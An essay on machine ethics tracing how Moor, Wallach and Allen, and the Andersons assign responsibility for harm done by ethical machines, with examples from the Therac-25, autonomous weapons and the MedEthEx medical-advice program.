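# How Moor, Wallach, Allen and the Andersons Divide Responsibility Between Ethical Machines and Their Makers

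## Moor's four kinds of ethical agent and who answers for them (1979 to 2007)

Machine ethics is the field concerned with making machines behave ethically. It is distinct from the ethics of engineers, which concerns how the people who design, sell and use machines should act. Its founders include James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College; Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009); and the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited the collection *Machine Ethics* (2011). They hoped to build artificial moral agents (AMAs), machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do, though the term does not imply that a machine could be blamed for its choices.

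Anderson and Anderson describe a companion robot that reminds the woman in its care that her favourite television show is starting. She has guests and tells it to go away, and the robot replies "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off, to the guests' delight. Anderson and Anderson object that the remark leads a vulnerable user to expect a loving relationship, which the machine cannot have. The example raises one question for the ethics of engineers, whether a company should sell a robot that talks like this, and another for machine ethics, whether the robot could work out for itself that the remark misleads her and keep quiet. If a company builds a robot with that ability, and it judges wrongly and someone comes to harm, does the blame move away from the people who built it?

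### Responsibility and its conditions

The word "responsibility" covers at least three things. People are morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. They are accountable if they owe others an explanation, whether or not they are to blame, and liable if they have a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. Each can apply without the others. The head of a hospital may owe a family an explanation for a death that nobody on the staff could have prevented, and the hospital may owe them money under a rule that applies regardless of fault. According to an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently confuse responsibility with liability and so lose sight of who is accountable.

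The current version of the entry (2012, revised 2023) lists three things that blame usually requires of a person: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; the ability to know and consider what might follow; and freedom to choose. Computers make each of these harder to establish. A classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all helped cause the overdoses. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose someone. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single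 person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

A different problem, the responsibility gap, arises when a machine does harm and the people around it had too little control over its behaviour to be reasonably held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this gap grows as computers become more complex. An artificial moral agent (AMA) seems at first likely to create such gaps, because it is built largely to cope with situations its makers did not foresee.

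### The four kinds

Moor asked what "ethical" could mean when applied to a machine. He distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and restated them with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical impact agent is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So does the robot camel jockey of Qatar, which contains no ethics itself but reduced the demand for enslaved boys as riders. Camel racing in the Gulf had long used children because they are small and light, and traffickers sold or kidnapped them from countries such as Sudan, Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to the University of Oxford (2017). Moor's example of a harmful impact agent is a program with the millennium bug, which stores only the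 last two digits of a year and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than those of the late 1900s. Its effects were good before 2000 and bad afterwards, although nobody had changed its code. Moor does not discuss who would answer for the damage, but one can easily infer that it would be the people who wrote the program, or who knew of the bug and kept the program running.

Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Cockpit devices warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is too close. Cash machines check the customer's balance, pay out the right amount and often cap daily withdrawals. Moor calls this built-in virtue, but he allows for built-in vice too. For example, a virus can turn a home computer into a "spam zombie" that sends junk mail to thousands of people. Moor again does not say who is to blame, but it is not hard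 to infer. The designers of a cash machine decided in advance what it would do, so they had the control and knowledge that blame requires. By the same reasoning, blame for the spam zombie would fall on whoever wrote the virus rather than on the computer's manufacturer.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor described them as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. His example was Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act: do not injure humans or let them come to harm, obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless that breaks either of the others. Moor thought these laws were an inadequate system of ethics. A robot that took the first one literally might leave its owner to prevent harm around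 the world, or block the owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. But he valued the stories' conception of a machine that reasons from principles to a decision. He left open how to build one. Programmers might write a large script that picks out the relevant facts and processes them, a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training, or a genetic algorithm might evolve it.

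Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit ethical agents. To settle for implicit agents, he wrote, "is to be content with too little", because robots were becoming more autonomous and would need more ethics in them. He thought explicit agents were sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. He also expected the work to help philosophy, since anyone who has to program an ethical theory soon finds out where it is vague. Anderson and Anderson (2007) adopted his distinction between implicit and explicit agents in *Machine Ethics*, an article in *AI Magazine*.

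Moor did not draw a sharp line between implicit and explicit agents. The difference "may in some cases be only a matter of degree", and an explicit agent need only act *as if* it had general principles. A cash machine applies its daily limit automatically, but its bank could add an exception for customers stranded abroad, then another for medical emergencies, then a rule for weighing the risk of fraud against the customer's need. At some point the machine would count as an explicit agent, though no single addition made the difference. If a maker's responsibility ended where explicit agency began, nobody could locate the point where it ended, and a company could reach that point sooner by writing more rules. Moor did not draw this conclusion, but his remark supports it.

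Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the prime example. Such an agent "generally is competent to reasonably justify" its ethical judgments, according to the 2006 paper (quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Moor observed in that paper that many people argue either that only full agents are ethical agents or that no machine could become a full agent. By 2007 he thought the field could proceed without settling the matter. A chess program makes good moves without consciousness or free will, and a program might likewise make good ethical decisions without them. A full agent would meet the usual conditions for blame and so would presumably answer for its own acts, as an adult does. That too is an inference, since the closest Moor comes to saying it is his remark that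 robots short of full agency would have no rights.

### Repair in place of blame

Moor makes the remark about rights in the 2007 paper, in reply to the objection that nobody can hold a robot ethically responsible because it is unclear how one would praise or punish it. He allows that robots might learn through something like praise and punishment. His more direct answer is that people could treat a robot of this sort as the cause of what it did and, if it was malfunctioning, fix it so that it acts better in future. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular version published two years later, he changed the wording about fixing the robot to "repaired or reprogrammed".

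As far as the robot goes, this is a good answer. One purpose of punishment is to stop a harm from happening again, and repair does that more reliably. The answer also doesn't make the robot a scapegoat, because causing a harm is only one of the conditions for being to blame for it.

Moor says very little about the makers in this reply. He does not specify who must fix the robot, who compensates the injured person, or whether anyone was at fault for putting the robot to work in that state. A company could accept the whole reply, issue a software update and consider the matter closed. The condition that the robot was "malfunctioning" is also hard to apply. Everyone can see that a cash machine has malfunctioned when it pays out the wrong sum, but an explicit agent may do harm while working exactly as its designers intended, because it resolved a conflict between principles in a way that many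 people reject. Moor himself wrote that we judge ethical decisions by "somewhat fuzzy standards that allow for disagreements". Someone therefore has to decide whether the robot erred before anyone can repair it, and if the maker decides, it is judging its own case. Product liability cases also require someone to make this kind of decision when they depend on whether a product was defective.

The reply also doesn't close Matthias's gap. A company whose neural network learned its ethics from training could argue that it neither controlled nor foresaw the network's harmful decision. Moor's best answer is probably that the company foresaw in general terms that its robot would meet cases nobody had planned for, and released it anyway. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as experience grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a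 program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Nobody would accept that surprise as an excuse today.

### What computers may decide

Moor had covered much of what the 2007 reply lacks almost thirty years earlier, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). There he considered computers that are not persons but make decisions affecting human welfare. He wrote that they are causally responsible for those decisions but not morally or legally responsible: "One cannot sue a computer." He concluded that wherever computers make decisions, humans have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is and how that competence has been demonstrated, and why, given our basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer than a person in that situation.

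This is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to do something. It is a short further step to say that people who neglect the duty are to blame for the harm that results. Moor also saw how people might dodge the duty. He suggested that a company spokesman might announce that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of employees with the least seniority. "The computer says so" should not count as a reason unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence, and he warned that economic incentives would discourage people from asking whether anyone had. Critics who fear that ethical machines will give companies an excuse have much the same worry.

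The 1979 paper does not divide the duty among "humans", a word that includes the programmer, the company, the hospital that buys the system and the doctor who follows its advice. In a case like the Therac-25, each of them could assume that somebody else had asked the questions.

In 2007 Moor returns to the two questions, separating whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether it should be allowed to. He treats competence as an empirical question. Where the standards are clear, as in checkers, a long record of wins establishes it. Where they are fuzzy, the reasons a machine gives matter more. His example in 1979 was MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

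Even if a robot were competent to choose a woman's next meal, she could reasonably insist on choosing it herself. The argument for letting a robot decide is strongest where people do badly. Moor thought the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was incompetent and that a robot might one day distribute aid better, perhaps even deciding more fairly whom to help first. Officials who put such a robot in charge would still have made a choice, and it seems right that they would owe the survivors a reason for it.

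In 1979 Moor looked for a general rule about which decisions to withhold from computers, and he rejected three candidates. The first would reserve for humans every decision they want to make, but a computer that diagnosed illness far better than doctors might save many lives. The second would reserve the decisions that humans make more competently, but some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it justifies a small loss of competence. The third would forbid any computer decision that humans cannot override. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduce deaths but have far more accidents whenever a human takes over, and he found the case for locking humans out persuasive. A passenger in such a car lacks the control that blame requires. Whoever removed the override would have to answer for it, although Moor does not pursue the point.

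Moor kept one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. He reasoned that we judge everything else by these, so if a computer changed them, for instance to promote its own welfare at the expense of ours, we would have no further standard by which to check it. He thought the ban would be a small restriction, since humans seldom revise their basic goals and values themselves.

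Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia disputes this conclusion. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a commentary in *Minds and Machines*, Johnson (2025) suggests that the ban is impossible to keep because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. Moor's relief robot makes this plausible. To decide whom to help first, it must favour the worst injured, those likeliest to survive, or the largest group within reach, and each ordering expresses a view about what matters more. Moor could reply that people supply the basic values and the robot only applies them. But his ban also covers priorities among values, and his definition of an explicit ethical agent includes resolving conflicts between principles. His 1979 ban and his 2007 ambition are compatible only if settling a conflict in one case is different from setting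 a general priority, and a robot that settles thousands of cases the same way has in effect set a general priority.

Even if Johnson is right, the argument does little to excuse the makers. Many of the values behind a machine's decisions come from choices about its design and training, and the people who made those choices can't claim that they supplied only the technology.

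## Wallach and Allen's Moral Machines and Wallach's later rules for designers (2006 to the present)

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had more to say than Moor about the people who make such machines. They began with a short article, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), written with the consultant Iva Smit three years before *Moral Machines*. It compared a robot that does harm out of ignorance with a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, although its designers might be at fault. With complex machines, they argued, "this kind of blamelessness provides insufficient protection" for the people at risk. To minimise harm, a machine has to recognise that an action could hurt someone and take that into account when it chooses.

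Allen and colleagues doubted that more conscientious designers would be a sufficient answer to dangerous robots, as they might be to dangerous toasters. They welcomed efforts to make engineers aware of the values they build into their products, but hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and different companies and research centres make its parts. Possibly nobody understands how the whole machine will respond to a new situation. An engineer can examine every consequence of her own component and still miss what it does in combination with the rest.

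They gave the small example of Allen's drive from Texas to California. He didn't try to use a particular credit card until he was close to the Pacific coast, where a petrol station rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged his account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases in between. Allen telephoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag. Allen and colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone they love a life-saving operation.

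The example also supports a different remedy. A person on the telephone corrected the mistake, and a hospital could employ such a person without giving its computer any ethics. An ethical component would also have the problem of modular design, since another team would write it and nobody could be sure how it would interact with the other parts. Allen and colleagues accepted that the project might reach limits, and in that case they wanted people to intervene more in machines' decisions. They also asked whether work on AMAs should wait until someone had settled who is responsible for the harm AMAs do, but left the question open.

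The makers can't use this argument as an excuse. Engineers who know they can't predict a machine's behavior have even more reason to establish its competence first, as Moor urged in 1979, and to restrict where it operates.

### Operational and functional morality

Wallach and Allen compare machines by how much they do without human oversight and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. A machine has operational morality if its designers foresaw the situations it would meet and fixed its responses in advance, as with a speed limiter in a car. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, described such moral decisions as "largely in the hands of the designers and programmers". A machine has functional morality if it can itself assess moral considerations in situations its designers did not foresee, though this ability may fall well short of a human moral agent's.

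In a talk for the Carnegie Council from about 2018, Wallach mentioned robots that bring elderly people their medicine several times a day. Eventually someone will refuse it. If the designers have programmed the robot to put the pills down and call a nurse, its morality is operational. If the robot has to judge whether the person is confused or has a good reason to refuse, and how much a missed dose matters, it needs functional morality. Allen did not intend a strict distinction between the two, much as Moor drew no sharp line between implicit and explicit agents.

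In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) asked who is responsible when an artificial moral agent breaks legal or ethical guidelines. He answered that the people and institutions that develop and market the machine will be responsible for some time yet, and that operators who direct it in a particular task will share the liability. He made no exception for machines that assess moral considerations themselves.

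### Three ways to build a moral machine

In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules for the machine to follow. A utilitarian robot, for example, would list its possible actions, predict how each would affect everyone, add up the benefits and harms, and choose the action with the best total. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach pointed out how much knowledge of the world and human psychology this would require. Effects also have further effects, so the calculation may never end, a problem Allen calls a "computational black hole". Simpler rules avoid the calculation but can fail in cases nobody thought of. Asimov's robots must obey humans, yet two humans may give conflicting orders. A rule against borrowing tools without asking is usually sensible, but not when somebody needs a crowbar to free a trapped child.

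Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought that Wallach and Allen were too pessimistic about top-down methods. Pereira and Saptawijaya had already programmed a narrower principle, the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, it allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. The doctrine fits many people's judgments about runaway trolleys, and the program also supplies reasons that people can follow.

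Explicit rules make it easier to hold the makers to account, because people can read them and use them to explain a decision. The designers choose the theory, define harm and decide which rule takes priority in a conflict. Wallach wrote that the values in such machines are largely those of the engineers or the companies they work for. He did not add that the engineers or companies must answer for those values, but it is hard to see who else could. Suppose a hospital's computer gives a scarce drug to three patients instead of one because its designers made it utilitarian. The designers chose that kind of outcome, although they didn't have those four patients in mind.

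In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires acceptable behaviour through learning or simulated evolution. Danielson had studied how social values emerge among artificial agents that evolve. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained a simple neural network to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, using cases such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved". Wallach called the results mixed. He thought the network would probably also need top-down principles to be accurate and to explain its verdicts.

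Allen thought that learning systems cope better than rules with new situations because they can generalise from limited information. But once they become complex, it is often unclear why they acted as they did. Learning and simulated evolution were also slow with the methods of the time, and it was unclear what goal to set for them. Allen and colleagues added that upbringing does not reliably produce moral human beings, so it might not produce moral machines either.

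Even when a machine learns, its designers presumably choose the cases it learns from, which answers to reward, how to test it and when it has passed. Wallach also counts it as bottom-up when the engineers do the learning, by building a system, watching it fail and adjusting it. In the online discussion of Allen's 2011 essay *The Future of Moral Machines*, one commentator objected that a machine that keeps learning after its sale may behave quite differently within days or weeks. He concluded that the main moral issue is how people educate and manage such machines, more than who designs or sells them. Owners probably do take on some responsibility, but the manufacturer decided to let the machine keep learning after the sale and could have limited what it learned.

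Bottom-up methods later attracted far more interest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines might learn human values by observing human behaviour, an idea he called value alignment. Wallach told him it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics.

Wallach and Allen favoured a hybrid approach, which they compared with Aristotle's account of virtue. Training gives the robot good habits, so it can react quickly without calculating. Afterwards it checks the results against explicit principles, and if it has hurt someone or violated a right, it retrains its habits or revises the principles. Allen compared this with the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wanted military robots to obey the laws of war. Arkin's "ethical governor" checks each action just before the robot takes it, and his "ethical adaptor" updates the robot's constraints after a violation. But Arkin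 treated the Geneva Conventions and similar rules as fixed, whereas Allen wanted a robot that could revise its own principles.

Besides choosing the training and the starting principles, designers of a hybrid must therefore also decide which principles the robot may rewrite and whether a person has to approve the change. This decision probably gives them considerable responsibility, because a robot free to revise its principles could discard the ones that made it safe. Allen admitted that such self-evaluation is very hard to build and is perhaps where the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction". Even a hybrid may not be enough, since Wallach thinks that many moral decisions also require emotions, social skills and a grasp of what other people believe and want.

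### Lawsuits, chess programs and contract killers

The last chapter of *Moral Machines* covers accountability. In an extract that Wallach (2010) published, he and Allen discuss an example from Peter Norvig of Google, in which robots drive half the cars on American roads and annual deaths fall from about 42,000 to 31,000. The example raises the question of whether the companies that sell the cars would be rewarded or would face ten thousand lawsuits over deaths that people blame on the robot drivers. Families who lost someone to a robot driver would know whom to sue, but the 11,000 people saved each year would not know that the cars had saved them.

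Wallach and Allen called accountability "a tricky but manageable issue". A new drug may reduce deaths from heart disease while its side effects kill some patients. Drug companies live with the resulting lawsuits. Free societies already have laws, regulations, insurance policies and precedents that help protect industries from frivolous claims. Robot companies would rely on these protections and lobby for more.

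Earlier in the chapter they sound much less confident. In pages that Allen posted in the discussion of his essay, they predict that product safety and liability laws will prove as inadequate for robots as copyright law has for the internet. Tracing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to its small O-rings took a great deal of time and money, and greater autonomy will make such work harder. They expect companies to stress this difficulty and push for no-fault insurance, and perhaps for giving machines a legal status like that of corporations, which would limit what the makers owe. Both predictions could come true, since the law may be manageable for companies that fear lawsuits and still fail an injured person who wants to know who was at fault.

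They also worried that calling a machine a moral agent might tempt people "to pass the buck". They answered that someone who hires a contract killer can't escape blame by saying the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. Even if a robot were a moral agent, its designers and users would not automatically be free of responsibility for what it did.

This is an easy case, though, because the client wants the victim dead. Robot makers seldom want anyone hurt. They are more like an employer whose carefully chosen and trained worker does something terrible. Many people would blame that employer less, or not at all, even if the law made the employer pay. The worker can also take some of the blame, which a robot can't. Danielson's review offers a closer comparison with dogs, which people can trust to follow some rules under some temptations but which remain their owners' responsibility.

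In practice, responsibility may shift without anyone calling the machine an agent. Wallach discussed programs that advise doctors on ethical questions. Doctors may come to rely on the advice instead of their own judgment, and they may be afraid to ignore it because a lawyer could use the computer's record against them. The program then in effect makes the decision, although the doctor still signs it.

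Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, reads Wallach and Allen's book as exploring machines that "themselves can be held morally accountable for what they do". The last chapter doesn't fit this reading well. Wallach and Allen point out that pain punishes only those who can feel it, and that a court can confiscate property only from someone who has property rights. Readers who conclude that nobody could really punish a machine can still accept the book's main claim, that autonomous machines need some likeness of moral decision making. They note that artificial chess players win tournaments without getting credit. Pritchard has some grounds for his reading, since Wallach and Allen leave open whether robots might one day deserve equal treatment under the law. He also asks how a partly formed moral agent is supposed to develop further, a good question that the book neglects. Parents expect to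 become less responsible for their children as the children grow up, and it is unclear whether a robot's makers could ever expect the same.

Danielson also objected to the word "(ro)bots", which Wallach and Allen coined to cover both physical robots and software agents. One of their examples of the need for AMAs is the American power blackout of 2003, when software shut down power plants with almost no time for people to intervene. Danielson argued that it is much easier to judge who is responsible for a single robot than for a large network. Companies can also use the broad term as an excuse. Power plants need split-second decisions, but programs that collect personal data from the web do not, and he saw no excuse for companies that run such programs without human oversight. This seems right, and it means that "many hands" is a better defence for the operators of a power grid than for the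 maker of a robot vacuum cleaner.

### The charge of abdication

Other critics thought that the word "agent" helped people to abdicate responsibility for their technology. Allen and Wallach included this charge in the title of their chapter for the 2012 collection *Robot Ethics*, "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" Allen had already replied to it in a 2010 interview. He took the concern seriously but thought that the phrase "artificial moral agents" might create "a kind of dissonance" that would make users wary of overestimating the machines. He offered no evidence for this. In the same interview, he warned that if a robot looks sad when a person looks sad, the person may assume that it has more empathy than it does. If a robot's face can mislead people in this way, the label "moral agent" might too.

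The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh urged Allen to stop at operational morality and keep wise humans in charge of the rest. Allen replied that many machines already operate with no human in the loop and hardly any morality. A driverless delivery van, unlike a car with a passenger, has no obvious person to take charge, and competition may drive out companies that pay for supervisors. He may well be right about the market, but removing supervisors to save money is still a company's decision, and the company ought to answer for the consequences.

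Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, wanted some human party to be legally and morally responsible for every robot's actions. She pointed Allen to British principles of robotics that included such rules. He dismissed the principles as either too bland or too "establishment", but he took his examples from other principles and did not dispute the one on human responsibility. He acknowledged several people's criticism that he and Wallach had concentrated on the abilities of machines and paid too little attention to the larger systems around them.

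### Wallach's rules and the named responsible party

Wallach later paid more attention to those systems. Wallach (2013), in *Engineering for Responsibility*, a talk in Arizona, warned that increasingly autonomous robots threaten a basic principle: that a person or company is responsible for the harm a technology causes. He presented five rules for "computing artefacts", a term that covers both programs and machines:

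1. People who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with others who do so or who knowingly use it.
2. This shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". Nobody's part shrinks because more people become involved, and each person must answer for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are morally responsible for that use.
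4. Nobody can responsibly design, develop, deploy or use an artefact without a reasonable effort to take account of the system of people and technology around it.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the surrounding system.

The second rule directly addresses the problem of many hands. In a case like the Therac-25, neither a programmer nor the hospital could reduce their own blame by pointing to the other. But if a court awards a family a million dollars, the rule doesn't help divide the bill among those responsible.

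A company could also use the word "foreseeable" as an excuse. Functional morality is meant for situations that designers did not foresee, so the company could say that the rules do not cover the cases in which its robot went wrong. The reply to Matthias's responsibility gap applies here too, since the company knew in general terms that such cases would arise. The fourth rule strengthens that reply, because a company that never studied where people would use its robot can hardly claim to be surprised. The fifth rule would apply to a company that sells a companion robot as if it could love its owner. Wallach later said that robots should not pretend to feel empathy when they clearly cannot feel it.

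In the same talk, Wallach also proposed a new specification for engineers, who already work to requirements such as that a device must not overheat. It would make clear who will be the responsible agent if the system fails. Companies might then avoid designs for which they would be culpable, and he thought this would often steer them away from systems that are harmful, opaque or hard to control.

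Danielson had given a reason to expect such effects. Trucks increasingly carry data recorders because fleet operators want to know what their drivers did, whereas private motorists have little interest in buying a device that could provide evidence against them. But the same incentive could lead a company to keep the risky design and name the hospital or the driver as responsible, even if neither has much control over the machine. The proposal would work much better if someone other than the company had to approve the name.

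### Autonomous weapons

Wallach's clearest case for leaving a machine unbuilt is his opposition to autonomous weapons. *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, a post from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), reproduces part of his argument. He considers machines that pick targets and initiate force *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, along with rape and biological weapons. One of his reasons is that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, so it is immoral to delegate life-and-death decisions to them.

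Taken alone, this reason would rule out too much, including driverless cars, which can't be responsible either and may have to choose between two collisions. Wallach's 2013 talk gives a better version: such weapons are objectionable because people can't fully predict or control them and because responsibility for what they do is difficult, if not impossible, to attribute. The point about responsibility is hard to reconcile with the contract killer example. If hiring a killer is no defence, a commander who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets should have no defence either. Wallach could reply that the commander is responsible in principle, but that investigators may never establish whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was at fault, and that this is too great a risk to take with lethal force.

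Wallach also has reasons for a ban that do not depend on responsibility. Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, escalate conflicts and spread to governments that build in fewer restraints. But Arkin believes robots could behave more ethically than soldiers in some battles, because they would not commit war crimes out of anger or fear. If Arkin is right, a ban would make it easier to find someone to blame but might lead to more civilian deaths. Wallach rejects Arkin's premise because he thinks machines lack the discrimination and empathy that battlefield decisions need and cannot weigh civilian casualties against a military objective.

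## The Andersons from medical ethics to GenEth (2005 to 2019)

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson based their position on the distinction between doing the right thing and being morally responsible for it. In 2007 they used it to answer the objection that machines can't be moral agents because they lack consciousness, free will and feelings. They accepted that moral responsibility requires intentions and, in some sense, free will, and that it would be difficult to show that a machine has either. But they argued that a machine needs neither in order to choose the morally correct action and justify it with an acceptable principle. They also doubted that it needs feelings. It has to take people's suffering into account, but they thought engineers might train it to do so without giving it emotions, which often lead humans to behave badly.

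The Andersons aimed for explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense, because they wanted machines to justify their choices. They thought a machine that gives correct verdicts without a principle to support them lacks something essential.

In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, eight machine ethicists and commentators reply to a critique of the field. The Andersons write there that ethical machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They call this "a good feature", because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically and they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on "its human designers and builders". This is more specific than Moor's "humans", though it leaves out the hospitals and families who put the machines to work. The Andersons present this assignment of blame as something they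 want and hardly argue for it. Much of the missing argument can be found in their method, in which people decide at every stage what the machine will treat as right.

A machine may cite its principle to give a patient's family an explanation, but doing so does not make it accountable. It has no duty to explain, and only people can answer if the family asks why anyone adopted that principle.

The Andersons were less clear about liability. Some critics had wondered who would dare to deploy ethical machines, given the possible lawsuits. The Andersons replied in 2007 that the liability already exists and that machine ethics is needed to "mitigate" it. Mitigating liability could mean that fewer people will be hurt, which is unobjectionable, but a company might prefer to read it as meaning that it owes less to the people who are hurt.

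Their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, opens with Moor's paper on the four kinds of agent, but it also includes people who reject the whole project. In the *Introduction* to its third part, Anderson and Anderson (2011) acknowledge that several contributors doubt whether machines can make ethical decisions at all. One of them, Drew McDermott, describes ethical dilemmas in a way that seems to exclude machines. In the general introduction, Anderson and Anderson mention the burden of preventing misuse only when they discuss ethics for the people who use machines. A reader could infer that an ethical machine takes over some of that burden, but their 2019 statement rules this out for blame.

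### Duties instead of a single rule

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian theory. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that the user entered how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affected, from +2 to −2, and how likely that effect was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The team moved on because the theory could recommend killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

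They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross listed seven: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. When duties conflict, he told people to rely on intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a procedure for settling conflicts and hoped a computer could extract one from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. In Wallach and Allen's terms, this combines top-down duties with a bottom-up way of balancing them.

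### A patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons began with medicine, partly because they thought ethicists agreed more about medical ethics than about ethics in other fields. Their program MedEthEx advises on one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

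Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. It would almost certainly cure his infection, and without it he will probably die. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from +2 if the action satisfies the duty as far as possible to −2 if it seriously violates it. Trying again to persuade him gets +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal gets −2 for avoiding harm, −2 for doing good and +2 for autonomy. The +2 for autonomy means that his decision is fully autonomous, that is, he understands his situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The ethicist judges that the worker should accept the refusal.

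The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives −4, −4 and +3. Anderson and colleagues trained it on this case and three others:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
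| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program also reverses the signs in each case to create an example of a wrong choice. It then applies inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering every correct example and no incorrect one. It starts with the useless rule that every action is better than every other, and adds and tightens conditions until the rule excludes all the wrong choices and still covers all the right ones. MedEthEx learned that one action is better than another if the differences between them meet at least one of these conditions:

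- autonomy is at least +3;
- avoiding harm is at least −1, doing good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- avoiding harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
- doing good is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal meets the condition that involves only autonomy. Trying again, with differences of +4, +4 and −3, meets none of the conditions because −3 is too low for all of them. MedEthEx therefore recommends accepting the refusal.

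Under this principle, the worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. The four cases were enough to settle all 18 combinations of scores possible in this dilemma, and the Andersons reported that the answers to the other 14 agreed with the consensus of ethicists. As far as they knew, nobody had stated the principle before.

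No set of fixed positive weights for the duties fits even these four cases if the weighted scores are simply added up. Respecting the religious refusal requires three times the weight of autonomy to exceed four times the combined weight of the other two duties. Challenging the cancer patient requires that combined weight to exceed the weight of autonomy, which contradicts the first requirement.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. Many doctors would surely want to tell the second patient that the rumours are false, even if the drug would help him only a little.

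The Andersons soon reused the principle in EthEl, a system that reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to notify a doctor that they had refused. The doctor entered the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to occur, and similar figures for the lost benefit. The scores changed as the hours passed, until the principle favoured a reminder and later a call to the doctor. Unlike MedEthEx, which only gave advice, EthEl acted on its conclusions. The Andersons treated notifying the doctor as equivalent to trying again, which seems doubtful because reporting a patient is more intrusive than talking to him again.

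### GenEth and its test

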